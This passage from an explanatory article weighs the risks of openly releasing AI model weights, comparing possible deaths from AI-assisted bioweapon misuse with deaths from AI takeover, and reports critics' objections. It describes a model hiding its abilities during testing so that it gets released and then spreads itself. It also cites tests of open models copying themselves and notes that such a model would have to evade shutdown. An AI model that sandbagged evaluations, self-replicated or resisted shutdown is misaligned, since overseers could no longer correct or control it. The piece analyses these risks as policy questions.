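To match 1.6 billion deaths over a decade, misuse would have to kill an average of about 160 million people a year, the equivalent of more than five COVID-19 pandemics a year by the researcher's figure of 30 million deaths. Righetti's scenario in which AI helps find new viruses has a 1.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people on average, which comes to only 130,000 deaths a year. A pathogen that killed half of humanity would match the 1.6 billion deaths if the chance of its release were about 5% a year, or 40% over the decade. On these numbers, misuse could be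 as large a risk as misalignment only if attackers could make something far worse than any recent pandemic and were fairly likely to release it.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of misalignment risk. Someone who thought AI takeover would kill 0.1% of the world's population in expectation would be comparing a million deaths from misuse with about 8 million from takeover. Open release would then have to cut misalignment risk by about an eighth to prevent more deaths than it caused, which is much harder to believe.

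Critics also doubted the benefits. One looked for safety research using the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found very little, because researchers mostly used much smaller models. Small models will become dangerous later than large ones, so developers could publish only small models for a while and keep most of the benefit. The researcher accepted that further open models might hardly matter for safety, but expected people to use larger ones as the tools improved. The benefit would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

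Another critic worried that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, lead its developer to publish it by mistake, and then spread on its own. In that case, open release would increase the risk that the researcher hoped it would reduce.

### When open release becomes harmful

The researcher tolerates open weights but thinks releasing them would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could keep themselves running without human help by copying themselves to new machines and adapting to obstacles. The case against release would be stronger still if models could greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, because attackers would no longer have to rely on known viruses. The researcher also opposes releases that would reveal major technical advances to competitors.

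Solving alignment could strengthen or weaken the case for releasing very capable models openly. If misalignment risk had largely gone away, the researcher might welcome such releases, but they would also have much less of that risk to reduce. The decision would then depend mostly on how well society could defend itself against biological attacks. In the meantime, the researcher wanted companies that publish such models to remove virology from the training data and campaign for better screening of DNA orders.

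The limit on self-copying models may be the closest to being passed. Palisade Research's tests showed that open-weight models can already copy themselves in the laboratory, but to survive on its own, a model would also have to find computing power and evade attempts to shut it down.
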